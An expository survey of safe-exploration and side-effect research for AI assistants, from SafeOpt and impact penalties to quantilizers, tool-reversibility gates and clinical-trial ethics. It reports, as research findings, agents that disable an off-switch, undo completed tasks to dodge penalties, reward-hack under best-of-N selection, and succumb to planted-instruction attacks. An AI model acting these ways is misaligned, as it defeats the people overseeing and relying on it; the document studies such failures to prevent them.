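SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with at least one option known to be safe and gradually expands the safe set. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses a version of it to tune the flight controller of a small drone. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts how well each setting will perform, with a margin of error that grows farther from settings already tested. A setting counts as safe if even the bottom of its predicted range is above a required minimum. The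 algorithm picks out the safe settings that might be the best or might show further settings to be safe, tests the one whose performance is most uncertain, and updates the model.

The minimum applies to every trial, so nineteen good flights do not make up for a crash. The set grows in small steps because a test gives little information about settings far from the one tested. An assistant could do the same by using the scheduling tool first for an event with no guests, then for a meeting of two, and only later for the meeting of eight. But it is harder to judge how close two tasks are than how close two drone settings are, since the settings differ only by a few numbers. A fault in the scheduling tool, for example, might affect only meetings with outside guests.

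In a constrained decision process, the agent earns reward but must also keep a separate measure of harm below a limit. If lost documents count as harm, no number of well-moved meetings can offset them. The limit usually applies to expected harm, so an agent can stay within it and still, on rare occasions, cause a disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, discuss two algorithms that are guaranteed to respect limits the agent doesn't know at the start. Both require that the agent already has a policy (a rule for how to act in each situation) that meets the limits with room to spare, that it can observe the harm, and that it is periodically reset. A deployed assistant may not meet the last two conditions, since a missing document may go unnoticed for months and nobody resets a user's calendar every evening.

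### Leaving the baseline only where data are plentiful

A developer can also improve on the baseline without running new trials. Safe policy improvement trains a new policy on a log of what the baseline did. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes the aim as a guarantee, with high probability, that the new policy performs better than the baseline. The main danger is having too little data on some actions. If an action appears only twice in the log and happened to succeed both times, it looks perfect, and a policy trained in the ordinary way would switch to it.

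*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) deals with this by counting how often each action appears in the log for each situation. If the count is too low, the new policy takes that action as often as the baseline did. It gives all the remaining probability to the well-tested action that looks best. Suppose the baseline sends emails for 70% of meetings, phones people for 25% and uses the tool for 5%, and only the tool has too little data. The new policy still uses the tool for 5% of meetings, and for the other 95% it uses either email or phone, whichever has the better record.

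Nadjahi and colleagues replace the cut-off with a gradual limit, so the policy can move further from the baseline as the estimates become more certain. This version takes somewhat more risk, but it keeps a guarantee and performed better in their tests. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) estimate the baseline from the log when people produced the log and nobody wrote down the rule they followed, as can happen with dialogue systems. Using this estimate lost little performance.

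This approach suits a developer with logs from many users, but it cannot discover a method that the baseline never used. If nobody has tried the scheduling tool, the baseline's probability of using it is zero and the new policy keeps it at zero, so someone else has to try the tool first.

### Why trial alone cannot rule out a fatal mistake

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the basic obstacle with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. Trying one reveals the answer but makes the choice permanent, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

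*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a related result about agents that are certain to become optimal eventually. Such an agent has to keep trying everything to be sure it isn't missing something better. Sooner or later, it therefore causes every event it can, including its own destruction, unless the event becomes impossible for it first. An agent that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too.

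Some definitions of regret hide the problem because they compare the agent with the best it could still do from its current state. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same state and may have gone to Heaven.

Any guarantee that harm will stay under a limit requires an extra assumption. Bandit theory assumes that the learner can recover from every error, and SafeOpt assumes that the learner starts with an option known to be safe. The remaining possibility is to assume that the learner can get outside help.

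### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that assumes the worst about anything unfamiliar. The agent considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each from experience. At every step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, say 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

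Such an agent would hardly explore on its own, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. It does this at random, with a higher probability when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent's own cautious plan would. It always does so when every plan would earn zero in its worst case.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it hands a decision to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to make something happen that has never happened before, even if nobody has told it what to avoid.

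The proof uses an imaginary disaster. Take any event that has never happened, such as the deletion of a shared calendar. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world exactly until the calendar is deleted, after which all reward stops forever. As long as nobody deletes the calendar, this model predicts everything as well as the true one, so no evidence can count against it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it in mind, and expects nothing from any plan that deletes the calendar. The chance that the agent causes the event is at most

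(1 − β) / w,

where β is the share of belief that the agent covers and w is the probability it gave the disaster model at the start. If w is one in a thousand, keeping the chance below 1% requires a β of 99.999%.

The assumptions are strong. The true world and the mentor's policy must both be among the possibilities the agent considers, and a model must be able to compute whether the event has occurred. The calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models. The performance results also do not show how long the agent needs to catch up with the mentor.

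The theorem covers welcome events as well as disasters, which is a further difficulty for anyone who wants an assistant to try new things. A sufficiently pessimistic assistant would leave the first use of the scheduling tool to the mentor, because that has never happened before either. The assistant could still improve on what the mentor does. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more often.

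### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

In the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues, a catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair, including a serious medical error. The agent's score in each round is its chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and its overall score is the product of these chances. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round therefore has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand rounds without a catastrophe. The agent never sees these chances and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

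Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent with a mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it asks about an ever smaller share of its tasks, even when the mentor would never cause one. They construct a world divided into many regions, where the mentor's answer about one region doesn't help the agent in the next. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most regions, and some guesses will be wrong.

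The positive result needs two more assumptions. The first is that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with safety falling by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies, simple enough that it could be learned if mistakes were harmless.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, updates the weights from the mentor's answers, and uses them to propose an action. If the mentor has chosen that action in a similar situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. The weights limit how often the agent is wrong, and asking limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the number of tasks grows, the total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of tasks on which the agent asks.

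The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward in a world without resets. The number of questions can grow in proportion to the number of tasks raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million tasks would involve about 100,000 questions with two features and about 530,000 with ten. Describing someone's inbox and calendar would take far more than ten features.

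Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which remains an open problem. They expect that starting with existing data, instead of no knowledge, would greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

### Does an assistant meet the conditions?

The table sets out what each method needs before its guarantee applies.

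| Method | What it must measure | What it must know at the start | How much repetition it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative bandits | A reward for every task | The baseline, though it can learn its average | Up to 19 baseline uses per trial at α = 5% |
| Exploring only where return is possible | Which state it is in | A starting point and the odds of getting back | Many steps in one environment |
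| SafeOpt | A score for every trial | One safe option and how similar the others are | Several trials of similar options |
| Constrained decision processes | Reward and cost separately | Usually a safe policy | Many rounds, usually with resets |
| Safe policy improvement | Rewards in a log | The baseline, or enough data to estimate it | Many cases of each situation |
| Pessimism | A reward at every step | Possible models of the world, and a mentor | No known upper limit |
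| Asking for help | How unfamiliar a situation is | A family of policies, and a mentor | Many tasks, some of them similar |

A language-model assistant often has no measurable reward. For example, a person whose meeting it has moved usually says nothing, which can mean that they are satisfied or that they haven't noticed a problem yet. Success is easier to measure in coding because automatic tests quickly show whether a change works, though they can miss the deletion of a file that no test uses.

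The baseline is less of a problem, because the developer can often estimate how well an established method works across many users. But that average may be wrong for the person asking. Emailing eight colleagues, for example, works better if they all answer within the hour.

How often a task repeats depends on what counts as the same task. If all meetings count as one task, the assistant soon collects enough data, but it may apply a lesson from a team lunch to a board meeting. If board meetings with outside guests are a separate task, the user may have only two a year. If the assistant uses the baseline 19 times before each trial, it would first try the tool on one of these meetings after about ten years.

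The same limit becomes very loose for the developer, who handles many more requests than any one user makes. At α = 5%, a service with a million requests a day could run 50,000 worst-case trials daily and still keep its average above the floor, but each failure would affect one person. A floor that protects individual users has to apply to each user separately, which brings back the long waits.

Several papers from 2026 extend such guarantees to language models, mostly by narrowing the task. In *InvEvolve* (2026), a language model writes rules for managing a company's inventory. The system tests each rule on past data and deploys it only if it does well enough to allow for differences between the test and real use. With high probability, a deployed rule is then no worse than the baseline. This approach suits inventory management because the costs are measurable, the baseline is explicit and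 the same decision recurs. An assistant could test the scheduling tool on a copy of the calendar, but that would not show how the eight people react.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how far a new policy can depart from a safe one. They cap how many times more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose an assistant can arrange meetings with a scheduling tool or by email. The safe policy uses the tool for 2% of meetings, the new policy would use it for 60%, and the cap is 5. The cap reduces the tool's share to 10% and leaves email at 40%. After rescaling, the assistant uses the tool for 20% of meetings and email for 80%.

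The method sets the cap using the safe policy's record. For each possible cap, it estimates how often the new policy would fail, giving more weight to recorded cases in which the new policy would be more likely to act the same way. It adds an allowance for the worst result on the next case. Starting from the lowest cap, it moves up until the estimate would exceed the risk the user has accepted. The method doesn't require knowledge of how the world works, but the safe policy must already take every action at least occasionally.

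In one test, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of a molecule-design problem. Without a limit on failures, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. When the share of rule-breaking proposals was limited to somewhat above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences because it wasted fewer attempts. A limit that high is tolerable when a failure is just a useless string of symbols. In another test, Prinster and colleagues used a related method to remove doubtful claims from GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. The method kept the share of false claims at or below every target they tried, and it retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did.

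These guarantees hold on average, up to a small error term. A developer can use them to judge whether a policy is safe enough across a population, but not whether one action is safe for one patient. The developer may also need to recalibrate when the mix of requests changes.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) adds a controller that decides whether to release a language model's output, to keep the failure rate below a set limit throughout use. If it can't find a threshold that meets the limit, the controller withholds the output. The guarantee assumes that risk changes predictably with the threshold or drifts only within a set bound, and it covers only failures that an automatic checker can detect. For example, a checker that looked only at whether a meeting had moved to a free slot would record a success even if a tool had deleted every document attached to the meeting.

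## How can an assistant avoid side effects that nobody told it to avoid?

A user who asks an assistant to move a meeting doesn't mention the documents attached to it or the other entries in the attendees' calendars. Instructions leave out most of what people care about, because a full list would be endless and a human colleague would not need it. A scheduling tool could therefore move the meeting, delete the documents, and still do everything the user asked. These omissions matter little while the assistant sticks to email, which almost never deletes anything, but much more once it tries an unusual method.

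Most methods for safe exploration need someone to define the harm first, as a low reward, a separate cost or a safety score. Research on side effects, meaning changes to the world that the task did not call for, looks for a general rule that would protect the documents without naming them.

Banning all irreversible actions would be too strict. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare an agent that can save time by walking into a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is a side effect. They therefore subtract a penalty from the task reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. The penalty should outweigh the few seconds saved by breaking the vase, but not the value of the omelette.

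### Measuring how much an action changes

One simple measure of impact asks whether the agent can still get back to the earlier situation. Once it has broken one vase the answer is no, so breaking another ninety-nine adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues fix this with relative reachability, which looks at every situation the agent might want to reach. R(x, s) describes how easily the agent can get from situation x to situation s. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks by a fixed factor with each step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty is

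average over all s of max(R(x′, s) − R(x, s), 0),

where x is the actual situation and x′ is the one used for comparison, such as the situation if the agent had done nothing. Each broken vase puts more situations out of reach, so the penalty grows with the damage.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of situations. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer gives the agent a set of other goals, which can be random. The agent scores an action a in situation s as

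R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing).

R is now the task reward. Qᵢ is how well the agent could pursue the i-th other goal after taking the action in brackets, and λ sets how heavily impact counts. Dividing by the second sum makes the result independent of the units used to measure the other goals.

The method relies on many goals depending on the same things. Breaking a factory machine interferes with every goal that requires the machine, so it probably interferes with the designer's real goal too, even if that goal is not in the set.

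AUP penalises gains in an agent's ability to pursue its goals as well as losses. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that people are about to switch off. If it disables the switch, it can pursue all its goals better than if it does nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

The meeting shows how the formula works. The table gives made-up values for four other goals.

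| Other goal | Do nothing | Move by email | Move with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the attached documents | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hold the meeting at its old time | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Book something else in the old slot | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Reach the eight guests | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The first column adds up to 30. Email changes the values by 3 points in total and the tool by 18, so dividing by 30 gives penalties of 0.1λ and 0.6λ. Suppose the task reward is 1 for the tool and 0.8 for the slower emails. The assistant uses the tool if λ is below 0.4 and email if λ is between 0.4 and 8. If λ is above 8, it leaves the meeting where it is.

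Two of the three points against email come from freeing the old slot, which is part of what the user asked for. The penalty applies to intended effects as well as side effects, so the task reward has to outweigh it.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant knows what the tool does to the documents. If it thinks the documents have an even chance of surviving, the tool's penalty falls to 0.43λ, and λ has to exceed 0.6 for email to score higher. If it doesn't know the tool could delete anything, the penalty doesn't protect the documents. This is a serious weakness for exploration, because an assistant is worst at predicting the effects of unfamiliar methods.

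### Choosing what to compare with

The obvious way to penalize side effects is to compare the current situation with the one at the start. But this can penalize an agent for changes that other people make. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to cross a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt to avoid the penalty. An assistant penalized for differences from this morning's calendar would have a similar reason to block a colleague's cancellation.

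Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it causes another problem when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counts as an impact at every later step. The agent collects its reward for the rescue, then puts the vase back on the belt to break so that it avoids further penalties. An assistant could similarly move the meeting, report success and move it back.

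The usual solution is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment only. The agent is then penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and has no reason to undo it. The comparison also has to look ahead, because a vase placed on the belt breaks several steps later, when it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent would not be penalized. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the future that follows the action with the future that follows doing nothing, assuming in both cases that the agent does nothing from then on.

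A side-effect penalty that compares the agent's situation with the wrong alternative can make the agent behave worse than no penalty. On a scale where 1 is the best behavior and 0 is the unwanted behavior, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98 in the vase task and 0.8 in the sushi task. An agent with the relative reachability penalty scored 0 in the sushi task when the penalty used the starting situation for comparison. With the usual form of the penalty, the agent also scored 0 in the vase task when the comparison was with never having acted.

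Even the step-by-step comparison depends on doing nothing being safe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so an agent at the wheel gets no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. An assistant has the same problem when it has cancelled the old invitation but not yet sent the new one. Stopping there leaves eight people without a meeting, yet the penalty is measured against that outcome, so sending the new invitation counts as an impact.

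The baseline is probably a better standard for an assistant that has been asked to act. If the tool's effects are compared with those of the emails, freeing the old slot adds no penalty, because both methods do it, but losing the documents still counts in full. The drawback is that the assistant isn't penalized for any damage the baseline would also do, and the developer has to define the baseline for each kind of task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a baseline for the car, but note that it is hard to define one that works for every task.

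### Results in small simulated worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grid worlds. In four of them, an agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase without then putting it back.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
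|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP compared with the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The table is weak evidence that penalties based on goals work better than penalties based on situations. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the step-by-step comparison and penalised gains. The penalised agents in the table also had a perfect model of their world, and a version of AUP that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

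Five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate world, but when λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the agent's ability to pursue every other goal to zero, so finishing earned 1 − λ, which was negative.

SafeLife, a harder test, is a game on a large grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Any changes it causes to green cells earn nothing and count as side effects. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, described side effects as an unsolved problem. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP with a single other goal, produced by a neural network that compressed each view of the game into one number. The table compares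 their results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The gains varied a good deal. In a second set of runs on the easy building task, the AUP agent caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalised agent, rather than 28%. A cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from their starting state, prevented more damage than AUP in two of the tasks without random changes. But in the task with random changes, the agent with that penalty usually earned no reward. λ was again hard to set, and at high values the AUP agent stopped moving.

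None of these agents resembled an assistant. Exact relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of situations, which is impractical in anything larger than a small grid. AUP needs a trained estimate of future success for every goal in its set, and nobody has such estimates for tasks in an inbox.

### Setting the level of caution from experience

Someone also has to choose λ, and in the meeting example any value from 0.4 to 8 gives the sensible answer only because the table lists the tool's effects. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust such a setting after every action instead of fixing it in advance. If a higher λ means more caution, the rule is

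new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α),

where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the target rate of harm, and η is the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05η. One failure therefore raises caution as much as 19 safe steps lower it, and λ holds steady only if one action in twenty does harm.

The average rate of harm is then at most the target rate, α, plus an amount inversely proportional to the number of actions. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an opponent, but only if the agent has some level of caution at which harm stops or falls below α.

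Lekeufack and colleagues tried the rule on a simulated robot crossing a square, using a recording of real pedestrians. A robot that ignored people arrived in 8.6 seconds but hit someone, and the most cautious robot never arrived. With the rule, the robot took 16 to 17 seconds and avoided collisions at three settings of η. When η was smallest, it hit someone because its caution rose too slowly. Even in the safe runs, it came within about 1.1 to 1.3 metres of a pedestrian, although the target distance was two metres. The rule controls the average, so single events can be much worse.

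In a simulated factory, the rule adjusted a conveyor belt's speed to keep failed grasps at 5%. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm grasped more items but exceeded the limit, because it maximised only the number of successful grasps.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine this rule with a version of AUP that works with language models. In place of estimates of future success, they use scores from any set of reviewers, such as smaller language models. The penalty for an action is

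Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is reviewer i's score and a₀ is a cautious default action. The reviewers don't have to agree on the best action. An action that they score much like the default gets a small penalty, and one that changes several scores gets a large one.

The researchers tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its options for harm, honesty, fairness, trust and respect for other people's choices. The table shows the averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps.

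| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates came close to the targets. With the loosest target, the system committed about two-fifths fewer violations without losing reward. The test was easier than real use, though, because an assistant rarely has such a dependable default. Here the default was always the option with the fewest violations, so the system had a safe choice, or at least the least bad one, at every step.

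The rule can also take a long time to settle. Suppose an assistant starts with λ eight adjustments (8η) below the level at which harm stops. After 100 requests, or ten weeks at ten requests a week, the guarantee allows an average harm rate of up to about 14% when the target is 5%. If the assistant starts at the safe level, the limit is about 6%. It is therefore better to start cautiously and relax than to learn caution from failures, even though the assistant will be less useful at first.

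The rule also depends on the assistant finding out about the harm. Overman and Bayati show that limited delays and random errors in the feedback weaken the guarantee only modestly. But an assistant that treats a user's silence as success will become less cautious even when documents are missing. If users notice only half the failures, keeping the rate of noticed failures at 5% means a true rate of 10%. Overman and Bayati also say their method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

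### Staying close to what people ordinarily do

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another approach, which does not measure impact. Her quantilizer is an agent that picks good actions only from among ordinary ones. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, the designer supplies a distribution of ordinary actions, for instance how likely a person would be to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by how well it expects them to do the task, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, favoring the more common ones. When q is 100%, the agent imitates people, and as q approaches zero, it always takes the action it expects to work best.

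If people take an action with probability D, a quantilizer that chooses at random from the top fraction q of ordinary actions takes it with probability at most D/q. The expected harm from side effects is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary behavior, even if nobody anticipated those side effects. Suppose one in a thousand ordinary ways of moving a meeting deletes the attached documents. An assistant that chooses at random from the fastest 10% then deletes them at most one time in a hundred, and one that chooses from the fastest 1% deletes them at most one time in ten. An assistant that always takes the fastest method might delete them every time.

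This bound can still be far too weak. An assistant that loses the documents once in a hundred requests still loses them about every ten weeks. The bound also multiplies when the agent chooses step by step. If it picks each of five steps from the top tenth, a harmful sequence can be up to 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as it is among people. Choosing whole plans keeps the factor at ten, but the designer then needs to know how likely people are to follow each complete plan.

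A quantilizer's results depend heavily on the distribution it samples from. If people's ordinary methods are careless, the quantilizer copies the carelessness and may amplify it. Like safe policy improvement, it also cannot discover entirely new methods, though it can explore rare ones.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds that quantilization has a better guarantee than simpler strategies when the agent's score may omit unlimited harm but only limited benefits. If the possible harm is limited, either plain imitation or full optimisation has the better guarantee. If the omitted harm and benefits can both be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. People's actions may then look harmless on average because the large hidden benefits of some offset the damage from others, and a quantilizer might keep only the damaging ones.

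Carey also trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simple games, each with a flawed score. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned points for leaning forward, so the fully optimised agent leaned over and fell. Full optimisation failed in a similar way in the other two games, and the quantilizers did better than the fully optimised agents in all three. Carey's summary that quantilizers outperformed the alternatives on these tasks is still too generous, because they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, at the strictest setting of 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied.

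The same issue arises with language models when a developer generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so a quantilizer's bound applies with N in place of 1/q. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true quality can rise and then fall as this selection gets stronger. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that this happens in models that control robots because, with more candidates, the winner is more often an action whose score is too high. Both papers consider a remedy much like Taylor's, spreading the choice over several good candidates instead of always taking the top one.

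### Checking whether an agent can undo a tool call

An assistant acts through a limited number of tools, each with a name and defined inputs, so developers can label each tool's effects in advance. This is much easier than comparing all possible futures. Several papers from late 2026 label tools this way.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for the hardest to reverse. R1 means the user can restore the earlier state exactly, and R2 means a limited, acceptable difference remains. Exact restoration requires that somebody has a full record of the earlier state, that the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A message sent to an outsider is therefore R4, even if the sender can delete it. Any call the system doesn't recognise is also R4, which would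 include calls to a new tool until someone had labelled it.

The 536 labelled tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to other software. About 62% of the tools only read data. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are in R4, the hardest class, so a rule against that class would block more than half of those 203.

These labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of the resulting 148 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were stricter. One source of disagreement was whether to count incidental notices. For example, a calendar change that automatically notifies eight guests looks reversible only if the notices are ignored.

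Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an agent to see where a gate based on the classes would have stopped to ask for approval. In 29 runs, an attack using planted instructions had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The gate would have stopped all 29, while a simple rule of asking before every change would have stopped 18. But the gate caught the other 11 only because of a separate rule that treats a web visit as a possible leak once the agent has read data. The classes didn't reduce interruptions either. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the gate would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times.

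The study's recovery tests are more useful for an assistant that relies on backups. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased whatever a colleague had added since. Restoring a database could also remove a new record, while making the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted. Merging changes kept the colleague's work if it was in a different paragraph, and left overlapping edits for someone else to resolve. Before restoring this morning's calendar, an assistant therefore needs to check what people have added since.

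Before each call, the system in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks a handwritten list for calls that would reverse it, and scores each from 0 to 1. An exact reversal keeps its full score, a reversal that leaves a loss such as a cancellation fee gets less, and an action with no reversal gets 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks anything below 0.80. For instance, if the list gives a refund a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3, the refund scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the system blocks the purchase.

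Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer-service tasks. For an airline, the average task score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models but fell for the two stronger ones, in one case from 0.66 to 0.54. For a shop, it fell for five of the six models. With a telecoms company included, the score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business.

One likely reason is that customers often want something irreversible, such as cancelling an order. An impact penalty lets a large enough task reward outweigh the damage, but this gate blocks irreversible actions however much the task is worth. A weak model's irreversible calls are more often mistakes, so blocking them probably helps more. The task score is also an imperfect test of a safety measure because it does not measure how much harm the gate prevented. Asking the user for confirmation instead might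 lower the score less, but Kang and colleagues have no comparable results for that version.

### Training models on what their tools change

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, train small models to take effects into account, whereas a gate works from outside the model. They built a simulated office with 18 tools for calendars, email, contacts and tasks, and gave each tool one of four labels. A pure tool only calculates, a read tool looks something up, a write tool makes a correctable change, and a destructive tool does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as destructive because nobody can make the recipients forget it.

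Each label comes with a rule. For example, the agent should read the current state before changing it, get the user's agreement before a destructive call, and avoid repeating a call that creates or sends something. A program can check whether the agent followed these rules by replaying its calls, without needing a person or another model.

Repeated calls are an easily overlooked side effect. Li (2026), cited by Kovalenko and Redchych, found that leading agents repeated a change in 56% to 74% of cases where the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. For the user with the meeting, this could mean two sets of invitations.

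Training on correct examples raised one small model's success rate from 53% to 99% on tasks like those in training, and from 52% to 81% on harder tasks, including new kinds. In a simulated shop whose tools the model had never seen, its success rate rose from 74% to 83%. Additional training against specific mistakes did no better than training on more correct examples.

The cautious habits transferred less well than the ability to finish tasks. Before training, the model deleted or sent things without the user's agreement 94 times in the office test. Training taught it to ask first there, but it linked the habit to the names of the office tools and lost much of it in the shop. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. The training therefore protects users least when the model uses a tool it has never seen, such as the scheduling tool.

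## How does medicine decide when to try an unproven option?

Doctors cannot predict all the effects of a new treatment, and they can learn the rest only by giving it to someone. An AI assistant is in much the same position with an unfamiliar tool. Doctors have worked on this problem for far longer and have rules about when a patient may bear the risk.

### Uncertainty, consent and stopping

The main condition is clinical equipoise, Benjamin Freedman's 1987 term for real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Researchers can assign patients to treatments at random as long as the experts as a group are divided, even if an individual doctor has a favourite. No patient then gets a treatment already known to be worse.

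If the scheduling tool is equally likely to be good or bad, its first user gives up 0.05 of a success on average. If the chance of a good version were 60%, the tool would do as well as the emails on average. Equipoise requires something close to this tie, which limits the first user's expected loss. It is stricter than a bandit algorithm, which may try an option that currently looks worse.

Patients must also give informed consent, which means agreeing to take part after being told the risks, the uncertainty and the alternatives. They often misunderstand what they have agreed to. In 1982 Paul Appelbaum and colleagues described the therapeutic misconception, in which people in a trial overlook the disadvantages that come from the research itself. For example, they may assume that a doctor chose their treatment for them when it was assigned at random. Similarly, a user could assume that an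 assistant chose a tool only because it suited their task, when it did so partly to learn about the tool.

Equipoise can disappear during a trial as results come in. A data monitoring committee, typically three to seven people independent of the organisers, reviews the interim results and can recommend stopping if one treatment is clearly better or is doing harm. Researchers set the thresholds for stopping beforehand because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If two treatments are equally good and the committee tests for a difference five times at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of wrongly finding one at least once.

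### Shifting patients toward the better treatment

An ordinary trial gives each treatment to half the patients throughout, even if one treatment seems to be working better. Response-adaptive randomization changes patients' odds of getting each treatment as results arrive. The idea dates from 1933, when William Thompson proposed assigning patients by the rule now called Thompson sampling. As *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* explains, researchers can also drop a treatment once its probability of being the best falls below a set level.

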